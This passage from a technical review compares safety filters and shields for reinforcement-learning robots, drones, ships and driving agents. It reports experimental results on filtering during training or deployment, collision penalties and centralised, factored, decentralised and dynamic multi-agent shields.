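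Suppose robot 1 can try a narrow doorway, which earns 10 if it gets through, or use another door, which always earns 7. If both robots try to enter the doorway, the filter holds robot 1 back and it earns nothing. While robot 2 gives way 95% of the time, robot 1 should try the doorway, which earns 9.5 on average. If robot 2 learns to hurry and gives way only half the time, that average falls to 5, and robot 1 should switch to the other door. Robot 2 may then change its behavior in response. The filter prevents collisions, but each robot's learning problem still changes as the other robot learns.

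The theorem's safety claim holds for any sequence of policies, so a filter that prevents every unsafe joint action keeps the robots apart however their behaviour changes. However, the convergence claim no longer applies to each robot separately, so the theorem no longer guarantees that each will find its best safe policy.

The theorem does apply if one central learner chooses the joint action and maximises a shared reward, because the team then faces a stationary environment. But the number of joint actions makes this practical only for small teams. For competitive games, *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the single-agent guarantee does not carry over directly, and proves a separate result.

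### The limit of training

Even when all its premises hold, the theorem covers only the performance a learner reaches in the limit. If a policy's return is 0.1 short of the best return in the filtered environment, it is at most 0.1 short of the best safe policy's return, but the theorem does not bound the number of steps needed to get that close. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work.

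Filtering sped up learning in some experiments but not in others. In Circle, SAC learned much faster with the rollout-based filter than without it. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered car crashes often because it pursues speed near a wall, and that the filter replaces these crashes with useful driving. The gain was smaller in Goal, where the direct route is often clear. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded learners reached the best policy for their water tank much faster than unshielded ones, but their shield made no difference to performance in the video game Seaquest.

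Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the opposite in their 2025 experiments, where PPO learned slightly more slowly with their shield in most tasks and much more slowly in two versions of a task called Bridge Crossing. In that task, the agent must cross a 20-by-20 grid without falling into lava, and each move has a 4 per cent chance of going astray. Without a shield, PPO learned almost at once to head straight for the goal, which is too risky under the safety rule. The shielded agent had to find the bridge or a way round the lava. It learned more slowly partly because its problem was harder, so the comparison does not show that the shield made the same problem harder.

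A learner can also end up with a suboptimal policy. In another of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot on a grid of 15 by 9 cells had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. The only shielded version that found the shortest path let the robot rank three actions at each step and did not penalize unsafe choices. The shielded versions in which the robot proposed a single action or was penalized for unsafe choices settled on longer paths.

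Action aliasing can also keep a learner from reaching the best policy, even though that policy is still available in the filtered environment. The theorem shows that a perfect filter does not lower the best attainable performance, but the weak learning signal is still a practical problem.

### The filter as part of the policy

The theorem's guarantee applies to the policy and the filter together. If 0.8 m/s is the best safe speed at the wall, action aliasing makes a policy that proposes 3.0 m/s just as optimal as one that proposes 0.8 m/s, so training favors neither. Without the filter, the first policy would drive into the wall at 3.0 m/s. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore state that a shield placed after the agent has to stay on when learning ends. Penalizing unsafe proposals does not remove this requirement, because a penalty cannot guarantee that the final policy makes none.

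In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles, using SAC and a filter that checked the joint action. When they removed the filter, the robots still reached all their goals, but 98.3 per cent of episodes included a collision.

Replacing the filter with a stricter one after training also voids the guarantee. Suppose the robot at the 1.2 m gap trains with a filter that requires 0.05 m of clearance on each side. It learns to drive through the gap, for a return of 0.60. If the filter is then replaced with one that requires 0.15 m, the robot still heads for the gap, and the new filter stops it in front. The robot remains safe but never arrives, so its return is zero. Had it trained with the stricter filter from the start, it would have learned to go around, for a return of 0.44.

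## Filtering in training, in deployment, or in both

A designer can run a safety filter during training, deployment, both or neither. The choice matters because a policy adapts to the conditions it trains in. A policy trained with a filter may rely on it, and one trained without a filter may perform badly when a filter later changes its actions.

| Regime | Strongest case for it | Main drawback |
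|---|---|---|
| No filter | Simulated crashes do no damage, and training runs at full speed | Nothing stops an unsafe action in use |
| Deployment only | Training stays simple, and the filter still protects the real robot | The policy has not learned to work with the filter |
| Training only | The robot needs no filter computation in use | The guarantee ends when training does |
| Both | The robot trains in the same filtered environment in which it will work | Training steps are slower, and the robot may come to depend on the filter |

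In every study below that tested the same policies with and without a filter, the filter reduced failures. Whether to also filter during training depends largely on how serious a collision would be then.

### A drone that trains with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared filtering at both times with filtering in deployment alone. Their task is to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors, once around a figure-of-eight path in 5 seconds. The policy sets the thrust of each rotor 50 times a second, and each step earns

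$$r = e^{-2\,\lVert p - p_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}$$

where p is the drone's position in metres and p_ref is the point it should have reached by then. A perfect flight would score 250, while a drone that was always half a metre off would score about 152. The drone must also respect limits on its speed, tilt and rotation, and stay inside a box 5 per cent smaller than the path. Following the path exactly would therefore break the limits.

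They changed training in three ways. A predictive filter corrects the drone's actions, a penalty proportional to the squared correction reduces the reward, and episodes begin only in states from which the filter can find a safe plan. They trained PPO with every combination of these changes, using five random seeds for each, and tested the policies from 100 safe starting states with the filter on.

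Filtering brought violations during training close to zero, especially when combined with safe resets, which exclude starting states where a violation is already unavoidable. Safe resets also made learning much faster and raised the final return. The correction penalty reduced violations and made the controls smoother. Combining all three changes gave the highest return.

A second experiment varied the size of the penalties. Here the unfiltered learners paid a fixed penalty for each step that broke a limit.

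| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Unfiltered, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Unfiltered, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
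| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| All three changes, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

The unfiltered learners broke a limit in 67 to 83 per cent of their training steps, compared with about 0.22 per cent for the filtered ones. The unfiltered rates are high partly because episodes continued after a violation, so one violation could last for many steps. The filtered learners still broke limits occasionally because the filter could exceed them slightly, with a penalty, when no plan satisfied them all. With the filter on, none of the trained policies broke a limit in the tests.

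Final performance differed much less. The best return after filtered training was 214.1, about 7 per cent above the unfiltered learner with no penalty and only 2 per cent above the best unfiltered learner. Returns had a standard deviation of about 14. If violations in simulation do no harm, a designer could get most of this performance by penalising them during training and adding the filter afterwards.

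Each filtered training step took about five times as long, because the predictive filter solves an optimisation problem every time. Although learners with filtering and safe resets needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, they would still have needed about twice as much computing time in this simulator. On a real drone, each step lasts a fixed 20 ms and the filter's extra 10 ms or so fits within that, so needing fewer steps means less flying.

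Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested policies on a real Crazyflie, after training them entirely in simulation. They ran each policy five times with the filter on. In each run, the drone flew a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. The maximum return was 375.

| Training | Return in real flights | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 263.5 | 47.7% |
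| Unfiltered, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 14.3% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 11.9% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 316.1 | 6.3% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 305.5 | 2.7% |

Filtered training raised the return by 20 per cent over unfiltered training without a penalty, but by less than 2 per cent over unfiltered training with a penalty. Violations in filtered training were much more common than in the first task. The simulator added noise and randomly varied the drone's dynamics, and the filter allowed for less than half of the largest measured model error because the measurements contained many outliers. A larger correction penalty helped here even with the filter on, probably because an imperfect filter makes fewer mistakes when it has fewer unsafe actions to correct. The filter lengthened each training step by only about 14 per cent because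 this more detailed simulator was already slow.

### Removing the filter

The simulated drone depended on its filter when the penalty weight was low. With a weight of 0.1, removing the filter cut the return from 212.6 to 11.2, about the return for following the path perfectly for 11 steps and then flying away. A weight of 1 gave the best performance with the filter, but the return fell to 31.2 without it. With a weight of 10, the return stayed at 210.7 after the filter was removed.

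When the penalty is small, the learner has little reason to propose actions that would work without the filter, because under action aliasing an extreme thrust receives almost as much reward as a sensible one.

Even with a penalty weight of 10, the filter is not redundant. Without it, the average return was unchanged, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights must have gone badly. The return also does not penalize broken limits, and every policy broke some without the filter, although policies with higher weights did so less often.

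Policies trained without a filter had the opposite problem. Adding one lowered the no-penalty learner's return from 222.1 to 200.2. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the policy had been earning points by leaving the box. But training with the filter gave a return of 214.1 under that filter, so a better-adapted policy could recover about 14 of the 22 points lost.

In an earlier experiment with a simulated model ship, *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) also found that a policy can come to depend on its filter. They trained PPO to follow a path among obstacles, with and without a predictive filter with a 25-second horizon. During the first 200,000 of a million training steps, the unfiltered learner crashed in about 40 per cent of episodes, which is roughly 70 crashes at the average episode length. With fixed obstacles, the filtered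 learner never crashed.

They then switched the filter off and tested policies that had trained with it under different penalties. The collision-risk penalty does not depend on the filter. It is larger when obstacles are closer to the ship or moving towards it.

| Penalty during filtered training | Collision-free test runs without the filter |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Correction penalty | 94% |
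| Collision-risk penalty | 99% |
| Both | 99% |

A correction penalty applies only when the filter intervenes, which in this design is at the last moment before a collision becomes unavoidable. The collision-risk penalty informs the learner earlier, which may explain its slightly better result. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the gap between 94 and 99 per cent is only five runs, but the difference between having a penalty and having none is clear.

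The ship's filter also had limits. In 300 runs based on real coastlines and recorded shipping, three ended in collisions with the filter on. The filter assumed that other ships would hold their course and speed, and in one of these three runs another ship turned towards the learner's ship at close range. In other runs, the filter's safety margin left the ship stuck among small islands. The filter still made sailing much safer. In the fjord crossing at Trondheim, the filtered ship had no collisions in 100 runs, while a ship that had trained and sailed without a filter collided in 17 per cent of runs.

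### Training with a filter and deploying without one

Yang and colleagues propose removing the filter once training ends. A humanoid robot has little computing power to spare, and sensor noise makes it hard to estimate the robot's state accurately enough for a filter. Their method, CBF-RL, combines a barrier filter in training with a safety reward, so that the policy learns to respect the barrier itself. Using the same a and b as in the barrier filter's formula, the safety reward is

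$$r_{\text{safety}} = w\Big[\min\big(a^{\top}v_{\text{proposed}} - b,\;0\big) + e^{-\lVert v_{\text{proposed}} - v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1\Big]$$

where v_safe is the velocity that the filter would choose. The first term measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The second depends on the size of the correction and never falls below −1. Both are zero if the proposal is safe.

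Suppose a robot 0.8 m from a wall proposes 1.2 m/s and the filter allows 0.8 m/s. The first term is −0.4. With σ = 0.5, as in the paper's navigation task, the second is about −0.47. The weight w is 100, so the proposal reduces the reward by about 87 points. A step at full speed towards the goal earns 20 points, and hitting an obstacle loses 1. The learner therefore has a strong reason to avoid corrections, even when they would not slow the robot down.

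The test used a simulated point robot that moves at whatever velocity it chooses and must reach a goal among obstacles. A run fails if the robot hits an obstacle or a wall. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter in deployment | No filter in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
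| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, a robot trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained with no safety measures. Training with both the filter and the safety reward improved results, but the reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the filter to the reward in training raised the success rate without a runtime filter from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 runs. The gap was larger with random disturbances to the robot's velocity, at 87.6 per cent for the reward alone and 91.7 per cent for both. Training with the filter may therefore help a policy cope with disturbances, but Yang and colleagues give only one figure for each method and don't report how much training runs varied.

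The filter had a clearer effect on training. Both filtered versions converged faster and avoided safety violations as they learned, so a designer who must avoid collisions during training still needs the filter. Yang and colleagues did all their training in simulation, where the safety reward alone would have produced a point robot that behaved almost the same way.

They also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the physical robot without a filter. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier was the clearance to the nearest obstacle, which the robot located with a depth camera. The robot changed its speed and direction to avoid obstacles even when its velocity command would have taken it into them.

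For stair climbing, the barrier was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, to keep the robot from catching its toe. The robot could not see the stairs and had to judge them from the position and movement of its own body. It climbed steps 0.3 m high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without CBF-RL. It also climbed concrete stairs outdoors. These tests show that the policies can transfer from simulation to hardware, but the paper gives no success rates for them, and the comparison on the stairs does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the safety reward.

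### Why the two papers disagree

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn against removing the filter even after training with a correction penalty, while Yang and colleagues present being able to remove it as an advantage. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. In both experiments, policies trained with little or no correction penalty did badly without the filter, and those trained with a large penalty did much better. With a penalty weight of 10, the drone also kept its average return when the filter was removed.

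The form of the penalty may matter as well as its size. A squared correction penalty flattens near the safety limit, whereas the first term of the CBF-RL reward keeps the same slope up to the limit.

The tasks also differ in how much harm one bad action can do. A wrong combination of rotor thrusts can flip a drone, whereas a point robot that moves at its chosen velocity cannot lose its balance. The path the drone has to follow also goes outside its permitted box, so following it closely conflicts with the limits, while the point robot only has to go around obstacles to reach its goal.

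The main disagreement is over what counts as safe enough. Yang and colleagues judge a policy by how often it succeeds, and 92.7 per cent is a large improvement on 51.4. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues want a guarantee, which no success rate below 100 per cent provides. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, the same policy failed 10 times in 1,000 runs with the filter and 73 times without it. Removing the filter makes most sense for a robot that cannot estimate its position well enough for a filter to work. The drone flew in a laboratory where a motion-capture system measured its position, so its filter had much better position data.

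### Adding a filter after training

Training without a filter and adding one later is especially attractive for teams of agents. Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning via filtered reinforcement learning*, train a single agent to reach its target, then use a filter to keep a team from colliding. Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2023), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*, extend the method to drones with uncertain positions.

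Each policy learns with one drone among fixed obstacles, so no other learner changes its environment. The learning problem does not grow with the team, and engineers can add drones without retraining. Hitting an obstacle carries a 500-point penalty and ends the episode. There are two policies, one for each goal area, and each took just over 11 hours to train. In deployment, a central filter looks one second ahead and makes the smallest changes to the drones' combined plans that keep the estimated risk of collision below a set limit.

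Safaoui and colleagues used learned policies and a filter to fly six drones at the same height through a 3 m by 3 m space with seven obstacles. All six reached their goals without colliding, and the filter took about 0.05 seconds per step, half the time available. A filter added after training can make a poor policy safe, but it cannot make it good at its task. For example, when a simple controller that headed straight for the goal replaced the learned policies, the same filter still prevented collisions, but one drone typically got stuck between two obstacles.

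In 100 simulations, the learned policies and the filter completed the task 99 per cent of the time. A conventional predictive planner, which plans all the drones' movements together, completed it 55 per cent of the time. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the planner's figure comes from runs without the extra constraints that keep a plan safe beyond its last step, and it failed every time with them. The learned policies still succeeded in 92 per cent of runs without those constraints.

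Learning alone also has drawbacks. When the conventional planner succeeded, it took a median of 150 control steps, compared with 236 for the learned policies with the full filter. The policies receive no information about the other drones, and the filter changes their proposed actions as little as possible, so no part of the system searches for the fastest way for the team to share the space. A drone can also wait indefinitely. In tests of a single drone from many starting positions, it stayed safe but failed to reach its target within 80 seconds from just under 2 per cent of them.

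Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, trained PPO and SAC to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight with three spheres in its way. They compared using a barrier filter throughout with adding it only after training. Training with the filter was harder, took longer and converged less reliably, but it caused no collisions, and the resulting policies followed the path more closely.

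Training differed partly because the unfiltered learners practised without obstacles, which made their task simpler. Adding the filter later is attractive for the same reason, since the learner can concentrate on flying. In 20 simulated tests, neither approach had any collisions once Qi and colleagues excluded outliers, while a constrained version of PPO averaged two collisions, or seven with disturbances. A real Crazyflie also completed the course with both approaches, even with a fan blowing at it.

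### Learning from simulated crashes

Large-scale research on simulated driving offers the strongest case for training with no filter. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy by self-play, in which the other vehicles are also learning agents. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. Training covered 1.6 billion km. If the cars had crashed once every 100 km over the first 1 per cent of that distance, there would have been 160,000 crashes. That would be unacceptable on real roads, but a simulated crash uses only computing time.

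At that speed, a slow filter would account for most of the computation in training. The simulator produces about 370,000 seconds of driving every second, so a predictive filter that needed 10 ms per check would take about an hour of processor time to check each simulated second once. A barrier filter with a short formula needs far less computation, and Yang and colleagues ran theirs in 4,096 simulated environments at once. The argument from speed therefore applies mainly to filters that solve an optimisation problem at every step.

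Learners trained without a filter can also practise dangerous situations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares a policy trained through self-play with one that imitates recorded driving. When the car ahead braked, the self-play policy slowed down and then steered around it. The imitating policy had not learned this response because such moments are rare in its data. A robot that continues after a collision, as in Wang and colleagues' cluttered room, can also learn to back away from an obstacle.

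A filter that prevents collisions can still let the learner get into dangerous situations. The model ship's filter acted so late that the ship often came very close to obstacles. Vaaler and colleagues note that the filtered ship could meet several such situations in one episode, whereas an unfiltered ship's episode ended at the first crash. They suggest that this helped the filtered ship learn from fewer episodes. Unfiltered training has a clearer advantage if the robot must learn what to do after contact, or if a conservative filter would keep it away from difficult situations altogether.

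Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the Gigaflow policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in its own simulator. It also outperformed earlier methods on recorded real-world scenarios, although it had never trained on human driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the distance between incidents as more than 3 million km. That paper describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with different software, as a step towards driving in the city of Tartu, but the resulting policies did not match Gigaflow's performance.

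Results from self-play can also depend on how the other vehicles are driven. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that policies trained with a simple reward almost never caused collisions when the other vehicles were driven by self-play policies. They did worse when the others followed a standard traffic model, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. Gigaflow reduces this problem by varying the rewards during training, so that the policy trains among drivers with different priorities.

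Training on more varied roads also reduces collisions, but has not eliminated them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested self-play policies in two kinds of traffic. Policies trained on 10 maps collided in 47 to 50 per cent of tests, and those trained on 1,000 maps in 10 to 12 per cent. With 50,000 maps and no human data, the rate was still 7.6 per cent in one kind of traffic and 8.7 per cent in the other. The learner's car was at fault in about half of those collisions.

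## Shields for several agents learning at once

Suppose two robots reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. They collide only if both go, so three of the four joint actions are safe. A shield that sees both proposals can allow those three and block the fourth. Now suppose that each robot has its own shield and the shields cannot communicate. One allows a set of actions A₁ and the other a set A₂. Neither knows what the other robot will choose, so every combination has to be safe:

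$$A_1 \times A_2 \subseteq \{(\text{wait},\text{wait}),\ (\text{go},\text{wait}),\ (\text{wait},\text{go})\}$$

If both sets contain "go", the robots can collide. So at least one robot's set must contain only "wait", and the two shields together allow at most two joint actions. That robot has to yield every time this situation arises, even when the other robot stays put. The loss is larger with more robots. If ten robots meet at a crossing with room for one, eleven joint actions are safe, but separate shields can still allow only two of them.

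The robots can take turns if their shields follow a right-of-way rule that is fixed in advance and based on something both robots observe, such as a traffic light. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an equivalent example to show what happens without such a rule. If each shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, the only joint action left is for both robots to wait.

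Designers have dealt with this problem in five main ways. The guarantees in the table hold only if the shield's model covers everything that can happen.

| Design | What it assumes about the other agents | Guarantee in training | Freedom lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised shield | It sees every proposal and can change any of them | No unsafe joint action | None, if the model is exact |
| Factored shields | Agents in a region share a shield, and neighbouring shields coordinate | No unsafe joint action | Agents sometimes wait at borders |
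| Decentralised shields | Every agent carries a shield from the same design | No unsafe joint action | In a conflict, the same agent always yields |
| Dynamic shields | Nearby agents share their states and proposals | Depends on how far ahead the shield looks and how accurate its model is | Little, but crowds need large shields |
| Assume-guarantee shields | Every agent keeps a promise fixed in advance | No unsafe joint action while all promises hold | Actions that would break a promise |

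### One shield for the team

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build a centralised shield much like a single-agent shield. They treat the team as a single player whose move is the joint action, and solve the safety game between that player and the environment. For the blue and orange agents in a row of cells, it is enough to model the distance between them. If blue is immediately to the left of orange, the shield blocks three joint actions: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, and both try to swap places.

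The shield leaves a safe joint action unchanged. It replaces an unsafe one with a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, the shield makes orange stay and leaves blue's action unchanged.

The drawback is that the game grows exponentially with the number of robots. Two robots on a 10-by-10 grid have 10,000 combinations of positions and 25 joint actions, while four robots have 100 million and 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

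### A shield for each region

Their alternative is a set of factored shields, each covering one part of the map and whichever agents are in it. In a row of six cells, one shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. Suppose blue is in cell 3, and orange is in cell 4 and proposes to move left. The algorithm turns this proposal into a request to leave the right-hand shield and a request to join the left-hand shield. If blue stays in cell 3, the left-hand shield rejects the request to join, and orange has to stay even if the right-hand shield has approved its departure. Because this can happen, the right-hand shield keeps other agents out of cell 4 until orange has left.

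Each shield handles up to a fixed number of agents, and the designer adds more shields to cover a larger map. This helps only if few agents meet in any one region. If the whole team can crowd into one region, that region's shield has to be nearly as complex as a centralised one.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs on four maps where two agents travel to their targets. An agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for colliding with the other agent, and gains 100 for reaching its target. Independent Q-learning ignores the other agent, while CQ-learning accounts for it only where it has detected conflicts. The shields were applied to CQ-learning. The table shows the average number of steps after 1,000 training episodes, with average collisions in brackets.

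| Map | Shortest route | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ, centralised shield | CQ, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 30.4 (20.3) | 8.7 (0.4) | 7.0 (0) | 7.3 (0) |
| Pentagon | 10 | 46.6 (11.6) | 11.0 (0.2) | 12.1 (0) | 13.2 (0) |
| MIT | 18 | 20.8 (0) | 42.9 (0.9) | 28.4 (0) | 30.0 (0) |
| SUNY | 10 | 34.8 (72.6) | 14.0 (0.3) | 12.0 (0) | 14.0 (0) |

Neither shielded learner had any collisions, in training or afterwards. The centralised shield also shortened CQ-learning's routes on three of the four maps. Routes were slightly longer with factored shields than with the centralised shield, which is consistent with the delays at borders. On the MIT map, independent Q-learning found the shortest routes and had no collisions after training, so a shield does not always improve the final policy.

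Factored shields also prevented all collisions during training in two four-agent tasks that were too large for a centralised shield. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the task where their paths crossed and 14,419 times in the task where they started opposite their targets. However, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards in the second task.

### Raising the collision penalty

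A designer could increase the penalty for collisions instead of building a shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this on the same four maps. With independent Q-learning, higher penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions, and the agents took many more steps to reach their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, under some policies, the agents stopped trying to reach their targets altogether. With CQ-learning, collisions fell quickly at fairly low penalties but did not reliably reach zero.

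The crossing suggests why a penalty can fail in both ways. Suppose getting through earns 1 point, waiting earns nothing and a collision costs C points. If the other robot goes with probability p, going is worth (1 − p) − pC on average. When this is positive, the learner goes more often, and when it is negative, it waits more often. If both robots behave alike, the two options balance at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+C}$$

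With a penalty of C = 9, each robot goes one time in ten. They collide in 1 per cent of encounters, and exactly one gets through in 18 per cent. With C = 99, collisions fall to 0.01 per cent, but a robot gets through in only about 2 per cent of encounters. It would be better if one robot always gave way, and the robots may learn to do this, but a larger penalty does not help determine which one gives way.

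Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, used trial and error to find the best penalty for each step in an unsafe state. They trained a line of simulated cars with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, starting with a penalty of 100 points and doubling it until safety began to get worse. They chose 1,600 points, but many runs still contained violations. In a second task, controlling storage tanks in a chemical plant, the same search led to 25,600 points, sixteen times as many. Finding these penalties took repeated training with violations.

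Penalties also become less effective as teams grow. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) trained simulated agents to spread out over a set of landmarks. In testing, agents trained with a safety penalty averaged 1.3 collisions with a team of four, 10.0 with eight and 38.2 with twelve. From four agents to twelve, the number of pairs that could collide rose elevenfold, from 6 to 66, while collisions rose about 29-fold.

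### Shields that do not communicate

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a centralised shield into one shield per agent. The algorithm picks a safe joint action for each situation, then tries to add further actions for one agent at a time. It accepts an addition only if every resulting combination of actions is safe.

At the crossing, the algorithm might start by allowing both robots only to wait. It first checks whether robot 1 can also be allowed to go. This adds only the combination in which robot 1 goes while robot 2 waits, which is safe, so the algorithm allows it. It then checks robot 2, but letting robot 2 go would also make it possible for both to go at once, so the algorithm rejects that action and robot 1 has the right of way. If the algorithm had checked robot 2 first, robot 2 would have the right of way.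 The order is arbitrary and does not affect safety, but it could affect how well the team performs.

Each shield must also track the situation without knowing what the other agents did. Melcer and colleagues therefore assume that all agents observe the same safety-relevant facts, such as their relative positions. The algorithm rejects an additional action if that action could leave an agent unable to tell which state its shield should be in.

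The decentralised shields were only slightly more restrictive on the same four maps, allowing 22.07 of the 25 joint actions on average, compared with 23.30 for the centralised shield. These averages include many situations where the agents are far apart and every action is safe, so most of the extra restriction comes when they are close together. Computing the centralised shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. The shields depend only on relative positions, so the same pair worked on all four maps.

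Melcer and colleagues also tested agents with momentum, whose speed carries over from one step to the next. They ran two versions, and the agents observed each other's relative velocity in only one. The table shows average returns from random starting positions.

| Task | Centralised shield | Decentralised shields | No shield | Violations per 100 episodes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
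| MIT | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| Momentum, velocity observed | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| Momentum, velocity hidden | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

The shielded agents had no violations in any test. Decentralised shields reduced performance somewhat on three of the maps, most clearly on Pentagon, but not in the momentum tasks. When velocity was hidden, the shields inferred it from successive positions, while the unshielded agents collided or drifted too far apart more than once per episode. A poster by Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training with decentralised shields, compared with thousands without a shield.

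Splitting a shield does not make it easier to build, because the algorithm still needs a correct model and a centralised shield, whose size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones, even though their worlds were small grids.

### When agents see different things

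Real robots often see different parts of the scene. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops the assumption that agents share observations. Without that assumption, each agent's shield must choose actions that are safe in every situation consistent with what that agent sees.

In one example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. No shield can work if the designer fixes agent 1's action, because agent 2 would need to know the state. If the designer fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can match or oppose it depending on the state. The right division of responsibility therefore depends on what each agent can observe. The number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of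 states, so Melcer and colleagues search them with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. No algorithm can solve every case of the general problem, and theirs sometimes fails to find a shield that exists.

In tests of the method, agents see only adjacent cells and have to move at every step. Each agent has a flashlight that reveals the other agent for one step if the two are within five cells of each other. The flashlight then has to recharge.

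| Grid and recharge time | Shields without memory | Shields with one step of memory | Centralised shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 6 × 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 |
| 10 × 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 |
| 10 × 10, 3 steps | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 |

On the small grid, shields that could not communicate reduced performance much more than they had on the earlier maps, especially when the flashlight recharged slowly. A shield that stores the previous step can narrow down where the other agent could be, and so can allow more actions. Despite this loss in performance, shielded agents had no violations, while unshielded agents had between 5 and 10 per 100 episodes.

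### Shields that merge and split

Agents that can communicate when they are close need not give up as much. Xiao and colleagues start with one shield per agent. When agents come close, their shields merge into one that checks their joint action, and when they move apart, it splits again. This removes the delays that factored shields cause when one agent follows another across a border between regions. The factored shield behind the border has no information about whether the next shield will admit the leader, so it holds the follower back. A merged shield checks both moves and lets the agents move at the same time.

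In grid worlds with four agents, factored and dynamic shields both prevented all collisions during training, and agents with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps. In the landmark task, dynamic shields and control barrier functions both prevented all collisions in tests with up to twelve agents. With twelve agents, dynamic shields had a somewhat better average reward, −129 compared with −138.

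These shields cover only a fixed number of future steps, so they are small enough to compute while the agents run. Xiao and colleagues present a proof that the agents stay safe because each shield is recomputed before it expires. But Brorholt and colleagues object that a limited look-ahead does not guarantee safety for all future time. As with the braking robot, a shield that covers too few steps can allow an action that makes a later crash unavoidable. Dynamic shields also lose their speed advantage if all the agents gather in one place, because their shields merge into a single centralised one.

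Xiao and colleagues also tested a version that learns the model. The agents first acted at random to collect 300,000 records of how they move, and a neural network learned from these to predict the next position for the shields. With eight agents, more than 90 per cent of steps were free of collisions. The paper's safety proof assumes an accurate model and does not cover prediction errors. Collisions can also happen while the agents collect the data, before they have shields. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, go further and learn shields for cooperating agents without a given model or safety rule.

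### Relying on another agent's promise

Brorholt and colleagues avoid using a centralised shield. Their cars drive in a line and must keep every gap between 0 and 200 m. Once a second, each car brakes, coasts or accelerates. It observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

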